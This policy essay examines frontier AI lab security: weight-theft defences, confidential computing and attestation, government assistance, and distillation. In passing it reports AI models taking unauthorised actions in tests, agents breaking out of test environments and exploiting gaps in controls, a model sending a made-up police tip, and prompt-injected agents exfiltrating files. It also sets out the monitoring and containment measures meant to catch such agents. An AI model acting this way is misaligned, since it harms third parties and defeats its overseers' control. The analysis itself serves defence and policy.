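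A company that sells text can operate under a low cap on outgoing data. If 10,000 people use the model at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about four bytes a token, they receive 16 megabits a second in total. A thief who hid stolen data in a tenth of that traffic would need 58 days to copy a terabyte. With a million users at once, the thief would need only 14 hours, so the lab has to set a limit for each group of machines instead of one for the whole company.

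Research is much harder to fit under a cap, because researchers constantly move large datasets and copies of models between data centres. RAND reported a heated debate about this among its experts. Some called rate limits an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Anthropic has since gone further than a cap for some of its systems, and by September 2026 it had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default (Fortune, 2026). It announced this after its own models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. The measure also helps prevent such actions, because a model that can't reach the internet can't break into websites.

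Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since a terabyte fits on a thumb-sized drive. They also don't protect copies kept outside the secure computers. The speaker in an undated talk titled *Security* said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected this to end. A state can also raise the limits if it has recruited the person who sets them or tampered with the equipment that enforces them.

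A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, because they are far too small. A page of notes takes up about five kilobytes and would get through a 10-megabit connection in four milliseconds. The cap doesn't stop distillation either, because the copier collects answers that the company sells. It also doesn't stop an intruder from inserting something, such as a backdoor in the model that would work only in wartime.

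### The delayed training run

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the weights better against theft and to improve alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks to tighten safety*. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

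The timing was good for security because there are no weights of the new model to steal before pretraining begins, and moving a run to safer machines halfway through would be much more disruptive. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and wants to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to security, monitoring and alignment, and more than 100 others are following.

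Amodei also disclosed that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He said the number was typical of what AI tools were now finding across the industry. Outsiders can't tell whether 18,000 is alarming without knowing how serious the issues were. Most were probably minor, but an attacker can combine several minor flaws to get far into a system.

Six weeks is enough time to finish projects that are nearly done, but far too short to reach the upper end of RAND's scale, where some measures take years and involve changing how a lab builds its data centres. Anthropic has not said which of RAND's levels the new clusters are meant to reach.

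Several reports confused the six-week training delay with a separate pause on releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay of the latest model's public release. But in the passage it quotes, Amodei gave a different reason for pausing general releases of new frontier models, which was that the classifiers that detect customer misuse were not yet good enough. He set no date for their improvement. He also described limiting one model's internal use while Anthropic strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly reports the release pause and the training delay as two measures.

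The distinction matters for judging whether either has worked. Better classifiers would be a reason to resume releases, but they would not make the weights harder to steal, and even a perfectly secure cluster would not stop a paying customer from asking for help with a cyberattack.

Anthropic had also paused some training earlier, over the summer, after Claude took unauthorised actions. From April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work. Tying the return to results rather than a date was sensible, and Amodei's promise to extend the November delay if necessary follows the same idea.

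### Whether a company can do this alone

Anthropic and RAND both think that labs need the government's help against the strongest states. Cost is the weakest argument for this. Nevo estimates that full-size level 5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion soon after its stock market debut, according to Scripps News. A $30 billion building would take more than a third of the $81 billion it raised in the debut, a heavy expense but a possible one. A smaller lab could not afford it.

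A stronger argument is that no company has enough reason to spend the money. Nevo points out that a lab suffers only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its models, and that investing heavily in security makes it fall behind rivals that don't. If, for illustration, strict security slowed a lab's research by 10%, the lab would lose about five weeks a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole American lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months, the country would gain overall as long as the measures cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 10 to 20 percentage points. But the lab would lose a large part of its lead over American competitors, who are rarely more than a few months behind, according to WPXI.

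The 10% figure is a guess, and the real cost could be much higher. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens of people, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can help by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

Protecting secrets disrupts a lab's work more, because it restricts what people may tell each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments, in which researchers know only what their own work requires. At the highest security levels, a lab would also have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. AI researchers make progress partly by hearing what other teams have tried, and many could easily find a job at a company without such rules.

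A lab can't buy everything it needs to protect its models. Even if it hires former intelligence officers, it can't lawfully intercept a foreign service's messages to find out that it is a target, or check classified files about a job candidate's contacts abroad. Nevo notes that the government also keeps to itself some technology for protecting hardware against tampering. These are good reasons for Anthropic's 2025 requests for shared intelligence and faster clearances.

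Government help would not guarantee that a lab's weights are safe, though. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security includes several American intelligence agencies. Agencies that could not keep their own hacking tools secret can't promise to protect a lab's weights, especially if the lab has thousands of employees and customers all over the world.

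Labs don't control their supply chains either. They buy their chips and depend on software from hundreds of other organisations. From level 3 upwards, RAND recommends that a lab monitor all its suppliers, including its air-conditioning provider. At level 5, all software and hardware should come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source. An employee's home computer can also let an attacker in. Hackers got into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, through a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer, though a fix had been available for more than two years.

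Anthropic is responding by replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This removes suppliers whom a state could infiltrate, but new code has flaws that nobody has found yet. RAND warns organisations at level 1 that home-made security products are more likely to create weaknesses than remove them. Anthropic has far more expertise than those organisations, so replacing the software may be worthwhile, provided that people who did not write the code test it thoroughly. Anthropic can't replace outside chips with its own, and a state that tampered with them at the factory or in transit would have access to the data centre from the moment it opened.

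Labs could still do far more without outside help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers can probably start on the first three of their five levels for protecting secrets today, within an ordinary company. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures for comparable models. Neither foreign spies nor a lack of security clearances forced the companies to aim so low, though either may have improved its plans since.

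Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar complaint to Fortune in September. He said companies should use their pauses to install serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing". Anthropic's 18,000 repairs support his view in one respect, because the company found and fixed those problems itself once it assigned enough people and computing power.

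A lab can therefore fairly say that it can't reach level 5 alone, and probably not level 4 either. That doesn't excuse falling short of level 3, which mostly requires limiting access, monitoring employees' use of the weights and keeping software up to date. A government deciding whether to share secrets with a lab has good reason to ask first for proof that the lab does these things, since spies may also steal whatever it tells a careless lab.

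## What the government is asked to do for lab security

Anthropic's submission to the White House in March 2025 contained eight requests about lab security. Four concerned intelligence: a channel for warnings about attackers, joint monitoring of rival AI programmes, a higher priority for spying on those programmes, and faster security clearances for people in industry. The other four were for two technical standards from NIST, government contracts that reward secure suppliers, and a study of how to secure AI agents. In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed legal duties for the labs.

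Amodei made the case publicly at the Council on Foreign Relations a few days after the submission. He said that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and were only a few lines of code, that people were surely trying to steal them, and that they might be succeeding. He singled out China and said help from the US government was very important. Ticong (2025), in *Anthropic Warns White House*, reported that he also wanted classified channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies.

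### Warnings, clearances and spying on rivals

If the NSA sees a foreign hacking group register a web address that looks like Anthropic's login page, an unclassified warning to the lab can contain little more than the address, because anything else might reveal how the NSA found it. The lab can still block the address, search its logs for employees who visited it and reset their passwords. A classified warning could add who the hackers work for and what they want, so that the lab knows whether they are likely to come back.

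Such warnings help against attackers who reuse servers or methods that an agency has already seen, but not against new methods or unmonitored employees. Anthropic modelled its request on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where banks, power companies and other industries share warnings. It wanted information to flow both ways, since labs also see foreign misuse that the agencies may miss. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, gives two examples from a report that Anthropic published in September. Iran's regime had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships, and an operation linked to China had used Claude to find Uyghurs in the Syrian army to recruit as spies.

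The White House took up the idea in its Action Plan of July 2025, which called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, with help from the Center and the National Cyber Director. The Plan's version was broader because it would share information about AI-related threats across all critical infrastructure, so its members would include hospitals worried about AI-assisted hackers as well as labs worried about spies. No evidence has been found so far that the AI-ISAC has opened.

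According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, companies and government engineers use Gold Eagle, the White House's clearinghouse for software flaws, to check, rank and fix reported flaws without duplicating work. A lab that takes part may learn that a program it uses has a flaw, but it won't learn that a foreign intelligence service is trying to use that flaw to break in, so Gold Eagle isn't the channel Anthropic wanted.

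Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would be the natural host for an AI-ISAC, but the White House left it out of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could stumble when it tries to work with critical infrastructure operators. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report proposing that the government treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would open a range of federal security services to the labs. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, would instead set up a fusion centre, an office where several organisations combine what they know about a threat. She argues that much of that knowledge is classified, and that labs and government don't trust each other enough to share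 the rest.

A classified channel is of little use to a lab unless someone there has a security clearance to read what comes through it. A government agency has to sponsor that person, and investigators then check their finances, past addresses and foreign contacts, which often takes many months. If a lab's new head of security waits eight months for a clearance, the lab misses the secret part of every warning sent in that time. Faster clearances would not stop any attack by themselves, but they would let labs use the channel sooner. Outsiders could judge progress from published processing times, though these rarely show how long any one industry waits.

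Anthropic also wanted AI companies to work with US intelligence agencies and those of the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to track what rivals' AI can do. An analyst with an intercepted description of a Chinese training method may not know whether it matters, but a lab engineer could probably tell in an afternoon. This monitoring would give early warning but would not protect model weights. Its visible result would be joint assessments that credit companies or allied agencies.

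A national security directive of June 2026 told defence and intelligence agencies to build closer partnerships with industry, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. It also told them to get the best models to their staff quickly and to avoid depending on one supplier, so it seems to be more about using AI than watching rivals. The White House also reportedly asked that new models be kept from UK AISI at first, which is hard to reconcile with closer work among allies.

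**Intelligence priorities.** US presidents approve a secret list of intelligence priorities, which agencies use to decide which foreign targets get the most linguists, satellites and informants. Moving rival AI programmes up the list would help officials find chips smuggled through shell companies. It would also help them check Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, on which much of the argument about slowing down depends. Since the list is secret, outsiders would have to infer a change from its effects, such as more indictments or blacklisted companies.

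Officials have spoken publicly about protecting AI companies from spies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC in October that commercial and state-sponsored espionage against AI companies was a reality. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called the protection of American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", as quoted in PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026). Counterintelligence means catching other countries' spies, so his remark doesn't show whether the United States has also increased its own spying abroad, as Anthropic had asked.

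Patel was talking about Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he hid a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI's staff found it on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. Investigators have not established whether anyone directed him or received a recording, and the case has not gone to trial. OpenAI found no sign that he took weights or source code.

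By OpenAI's account, its own staff and AI tools found the covert recording device and identified the suspect, and the company then called the FBI. A secret warning from the government would have helped only if an agency already suspected him. According to the complaint cited in The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, he had spent about a month asking an internal AI assistant about meeting rooms and calendars. A lab can monitor for such questions without outside help.

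### Standards for computing clusters

Anthropic asked NIST for cyber and physical security standards covering the chip clusters that train and run AI models. Such a standard lists controls in enough detail for an inspector to check each one, for example who may enter the room, how the machines log access to the weights, and how fast data may leave. It would help most against attackers less capable than a leading state.

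A published NIST document about clusters would confirm that this has happened. In December 2025 NIST released a draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, but it gives guidelines for the cybersecurity risks of AI systems in general, including an ordinary company's chatbot. The Action Plan also called for standards for high-security AI data centres intended for military and intelligence use.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls into 262 controls for protecting model weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 methods of attack, and RAND thinks a lab could introduce them within six to twelve months. Because RAND worked from NIST's catalogue, NIST could adopt much of the list with little rewriting. A NIST version would have more authority in contracts and laws than RAND's.

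### Confidential computing

Anthropic asked NIST for standards for confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it. A computer can encrypt data on its disk and data it sends over a network, but it normally has to decrypt the data to work with it. A model's weights are therefore unencrypted in memory while it answers questions, and anyone who controls the machine's operating system can copy them.

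In confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts whatever that area writes to main memory, using a key that never leaves the chip. The operating system, the cloud provider's administrators and a hacker with full control of the machine can read only the encrypted data. Some AI chips instead keep data unencrypted in memory inside the same package as the processor, and block everyone else from reading it.

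Encryption alone would not be enough, because a thief could load a program of his own into the protected area and ask for the weights. The hardware therefore has to prove which program is running. This is called remote attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The lab approves a program for running the model and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
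2. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
3. When a machine starts, its processor computes the fingerprint of the program it has actually loaded. It signs the result with a secret key built into the chip at the factory.
4. The key server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
5. If both are right, the server sends the key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights there.

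If an administrator adds a line of code that copies the weights to a file, the fingerprint changes and the key never arrives. The lab no longer has to trust everyone who can log in to its machines, so it is much better protected against hackers and corrupt insiders. A NIST standard could set out what a chip must prove, how to check that proof and which attacks the chip must withstand. Buyers could then compare chips from different makers, and certified products would show that the standard was in use.

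Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If the approved version has a flaw that lets a user read memory, the hardware will still protect the flawed program. A spy who can get a bad version approved doesn't need to break any encryption, so the approval process needs guarding.

Physical access is a bigger problem. In October 2025, academic researchers in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. Recent Intel and AMD chips scramble the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so the researchers could use the repeated patterns to recover the chip's secret signing keys. Anyone with such a key can forge the proof in step 3. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation relies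 on the processor beside them. The chipmakers don't promise to stop attacks by someone who can open the machine. That is reasonable for most customers, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe a technician to get that access.

Attackers can sometimes also infer secrets from how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. A state that has stolen a manufacturer's keys could pass off its own hardware as genuine. Like a cap on outgoing data, confidential computing does not protect against distillation or a researcher who remembers how a training method works.

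Encryption would also cost money. If it slowed a cluster of 100,000 chips by 5%, the lab would lose the work of 5,000 chips, worth about $131 million a year at the price of $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier for the Center's budget. A large lab can afford that, but it may be more concerned about training, when researchers constantly inspect and change the model. That is hard to do in a system designed to keep people from looking inside, so it is easier to start by protecting finished models.

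### Contracts, and a study of agents

The government can set security conditions when it buys AI, and a lab that wants the contract has to meet them. Anthropic asked the government to create incentives for security this way, through procurement requirements "for systems supporting federal government deployments". Taken literally, that wording covers only the copies of a model's weights used for federal work. Labs often use the same weights to serve other customers, so a thief could steal them from a less secure site. The requirements would protect the model only if they covered every place where the lab keeps the weights.

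Anyone could read new security clauses in federal contracts. Congress moved towards such clauses in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which told the Pentagon to draw up cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. But contract conditions don't bind a supplier the government refuses to buy from, and since February 2026 the government has largely refused to buy from Anthropic, at least on paper.

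The last request was for the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security "highly agentic" models, which work mostly by themselves, may need. The choice makes sense because the Energy Department guards nuclear material and the Director of National Intelligence knows how spies work. An agent with access to a lab's systems resembles an employee who works quickly and without breaks, and who may be following somebody else's instructions. The study might recommend, for example, that no agent ever be able to read its own weights. An unclassified summary would show outsiders that the agencies had done the study.

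The table gives the status of all eight requests. "Unclear" means that the public evidence does not settle the matter either way.

| Request of March 2025 | What an outsider could see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence channels | A named body with members and regular alerts | Planned in July 2025; nothing found on a launch. Gold Eagle handles software flaws (Gold) |
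| Joint monitoring with agencies and allies | Joint assessments that credit companies or allies | Partial. Agencies told to work more closely with industry (ExecutiveGov) |
| Higher priority for spying on rival AI | Almost nothing directly | Unclear. Officials stress catching spies at home (PJ Media) |
| Faster clearances | Shorter published processing times | Unclear |
| Standards for AI clusters | A NIST standard for clusters | Partial. A general NIST draft (NIST); a private list of controls for weights (RAND) |
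| Standards for confidential computing | A NIST standard and certified products | Unclear |
| Procurement incentives | Security clauses in contracts | Begun for the Pentagon by law; effect unclear |
| Study of highly agentic models | An unclassified summary | Unclear. Other agencies issued related guidance in October |

### The October 2026 guidance

In the summer of 2026 several companies' agents broke out of their test environments, and the government took up the subject of the proposed study. On 16 October the Center, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while a company trains or tests AI agents. The practices cover five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

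The agencies use the term "SI control incident" when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around the operator's rules or security measures. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyberattack it would be the target. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a near-miss that could foreseeably have become an incident has its own definition, and the agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit gaps in their controls.

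Many of the practices would also hinder a thief. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want operators to let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, and to pay particular attention to channels an agent could use to copy model weights or run a model unobserved. They also recommend planting canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something out of bounds. A foreign hacker who got into the same cluster would encounter the gateway and decoys too. The agencies also say operators should decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when monitoring fails, and should check that the containment works before restarting them.

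The definition of a control incident leaves out one case that matters for espionage. If a foreign service hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent follows them and sends out files, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so they don't count this as a control incident. The distinction is sensible in principle because a person is responsible. But a lab that discovers a strange transfer won't know whether the agent was instructed, so it should report the transfer before trying to classify it.

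The agencies ask labs to report incidents and near-misses to the Center and the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. Reporting is voluntary, except where existing law requires it. This partly resembles the communication channel Anthropic requested, but the reports cover model misbehavior, and the arrangement doesn't give labs warnings about spies.

An executive of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*) that the guidance is for labs and leaves out the organisations their agents harmed. He counts about 30 unauthorised actions that four labs disclosed between July and October, roughly half of which reached an outside party. He sells security services to possible victims, but that doesn't affect his figures on delay. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had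 sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Labs that need more than two months to discover what their own models did might take at least as long to discover a careful spy.

NIST plans to update its core guidance on responding to incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part of the update would cover attacks against AI systems, and another may cover harm the systems cause. NIST also intends to examine what information organisations need to share after an incident. These steps are useful, but labs don't have to follow any of the results.

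### Action against distillation

The agencies have been most specific about distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies concluded these companies had been extracting abilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies used resellers called "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from. Anthropic had accused three of the six in February, and the advisory gave that complaint official backing and extended it to the other three.

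The agencies advised labs to look for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscriptions. They also advised labs to share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, because a copier can spread its questions over several companies so that none of them sees anything unusual. Another suggestion was to subtly change the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This would also harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected. If a lab with ten million users wrongly suspected one in a thousand, it would give 10,000 people worse answers without telling them.

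OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A House committee's report and Representative Bill Huizenga's bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, both encouraged a government-supported centre for such sharing. The bill would also direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and to consider sanctions against them. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar promise that month.

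An article on the Chinese website Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed Huizenga's bill. If so, the Senate had still not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to do so. She argues that the bill would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. The Huxiu article also explains that existing law falls short because prosecutors can rarely reach suspects abroad, and a company that sues over trade secrets has trouble proving that a rival's ability came from the answers of the company's model. Sanctions don't require a trial, but the government would still need good evidence, because developers also routinely use distillation on their own models.

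Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced a gentler bill on 22 October. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* says that NIST would have 180 days to start work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards against them. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for establishing them. Bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

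### The duties Anthropic added in 2026

In March 2025 Anthropic mostly asked the government to act. In the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law should also require large developers to protect themselves. Each would need a security programme covering its weights, its training and inference systems, its internal development and the access it gives to partners. The developer would describe the programme publicly in general terms and give the responsible agency the details on request.

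Developers would also have to hire people to regularly try to break into their systems, a practice called penetration testing. The tests would cover algorithmic secrets and insider threats as well as model weights. A tester might try to talk an engineer into describing an unpublished training method, or take a job as a contractor and see how much she could copy in a month. The developer would tell the agency what kinds of problems the tests had found and how much progress it had made in fixing them.

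Outside evaluators with special access would need security to match, because a small nonprofit that is lent an unprotected model becomes a target for break-ins. Developers would also get channels for reporting distillation to the agency and to each other.

The Framework requires a programme to be robust against external and insider threats and "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but it sets no RAND level or other fixed standard. Amodei's complaint that fixed lists go out of date is a reason for flexible wording, but a company could claim that almost any programme satisfies it. The law would work better if the agency could set a minimum standard for the most capable models, such as RAND's 262 controls, and revise it every year.

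The Framework's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would also apply to stolen weights. That is soon enough for a regulator keeping records but too slow for an intelligence agency trying to interrupt a theft, since the copying could be over sooner. A pending Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would give large Pentagon AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents, which is closer to what a defender needs. The Framework also defines theft more narrowly than Congress's main rival proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026). The House bill counts unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident, while the Framework requires that someone take them out or maliciously change them. If an employee were caught opening the files without permission, only the House bill would require a report, at the point when a warning to other labs would help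 most.

Amodei's essay of the same month adds that AI companies "should work with the government to defend against major threat actors". Most concretely, the Framework suggests that agencies eventually try running penetration tests, either themselves or jointly with companies. This could be the most valuable form of help. Private testers can imitate a criminal gang well, but only a few governments know how the best state hackers work, and the NSA employs some of those hackers. The test would also give the NSA a detailed record of the lab's weaknesses, so the company would want firm rules about who keeps that record and for how long.

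### Objections to government help

Most of the security help Anthropic requests would cost taxpayers little. A team of ten specialists, at the $300,000 a year each assumed earlier, would cost $250,000 for a month-long test of one lab. Testing five labs twice a year would cost $2.5 million, which the labs could easily pay themselves. But the specialists' time is scarce, and a team that spends a month attacking an AI lab can't spend that month working on the power grid.

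Because a theft would harm the public, some government help is justified, but not for companies that neglect what they can do alone. In December, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's security level 3. Reuters could not verify this. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the security researcher Brianna Rosen told the Financial Times that labs need classified threat assessments and government expertise, while Anne Neuberger, who oversaw cyber policy in Biden's White House, wants the government to require more of the labs. These views are compatible, since the government could give every lab urgent warnings and reserve its penetration testers and secret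 briefings for labs that meet level 3.

Closer ties with intelligence agencies bring secrecy and vetting, but AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. Normally only American citizens can get a clearance. If warnings about a project go only to cleared people, colleagues may be unable to tell a foreign researcher why she has lost access to it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks the danger from China outweighs such drawbacks and wants labs treated as strategic national assets, although he has written at length about the harm of excessive government secrecy. He also points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months.

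Two episodes from 2026 illustrate the objection. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reported that June restrictions on foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. In October OpenAI fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and they published a letter contesting how it had treated them. The OpenAI case doesn't involve the government, but stricter rules will produce more such disputes, some involving people who wanted to warn the public about a risk.

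Screening people by nationality would also work badly. Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020, studied at American universities and had worked for Meta and Microsoft. A ban on people like him would exclude thousands of honest engineers to catch very few spies, and it would miss every American a foreign service had bribed. Limits on what anyone can copy, including citizens and senior managers, don't have this weakness. Confidential computing and nearly all of RAND's controls work this way.

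The NSA tests AI models, wants access to all of them for its own work, and would be among the agencies defending the labs. It might therefore be reluctant to criticise a lab whose model it relies on, or be tempted to ask a favour of a lab that relies on its warnings. Amodei wrote in his June essay that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needs checks on its power, but he did not apply this to his own request for joint defence. It would be sensible for one agency to protect the labs and another to buy from them, with an inspector general reading the agreements.

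Anthropic is asking an administration that has called it a supply-chain risk to help protect it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that a federal judge had described that label as "Orwellian", although an appeals court later upheld it. An official angry with Anthropic could delay a clearance or leave the company off a list of recipients for threat warnings. Because the warnings are secret, outsiders could not tell a withheld warning from the absence of a threat.

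Anthropic's working relationship with the government has held up better than its political one. In early December the NSA told agencies that run national-security systems to strengthen their encryption, after AI companies had reported discoveries that might weaken it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quoted a view that the labs had disclosed responsibly and that the government had moved fast. Anthropic was among the companies supporting the change, and that week it announced a method that future quantum computers could use against even some of the newer encryption. Discoveries like these are worth stealing, so the NSA has its own reason to keep Anthropic's systems safe, whatever the White House thinks of the company.

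An obligation to warn labs would be stronger than a reason to, though. American intelligence agencies already have a formal duty to warn people when they learn that someone intends to kill or kidnap them, regardless of whether officials like those people. A similar rule for AI labs would require an agency that learns of a planned theft of model weights to tell the lab promptly, or to record its reasons for not doing so. Anthropic has not proposed this in its submission or its Framework. The rule would cost almost nothing, and it would protect labs whether or not they are in favour with the government.
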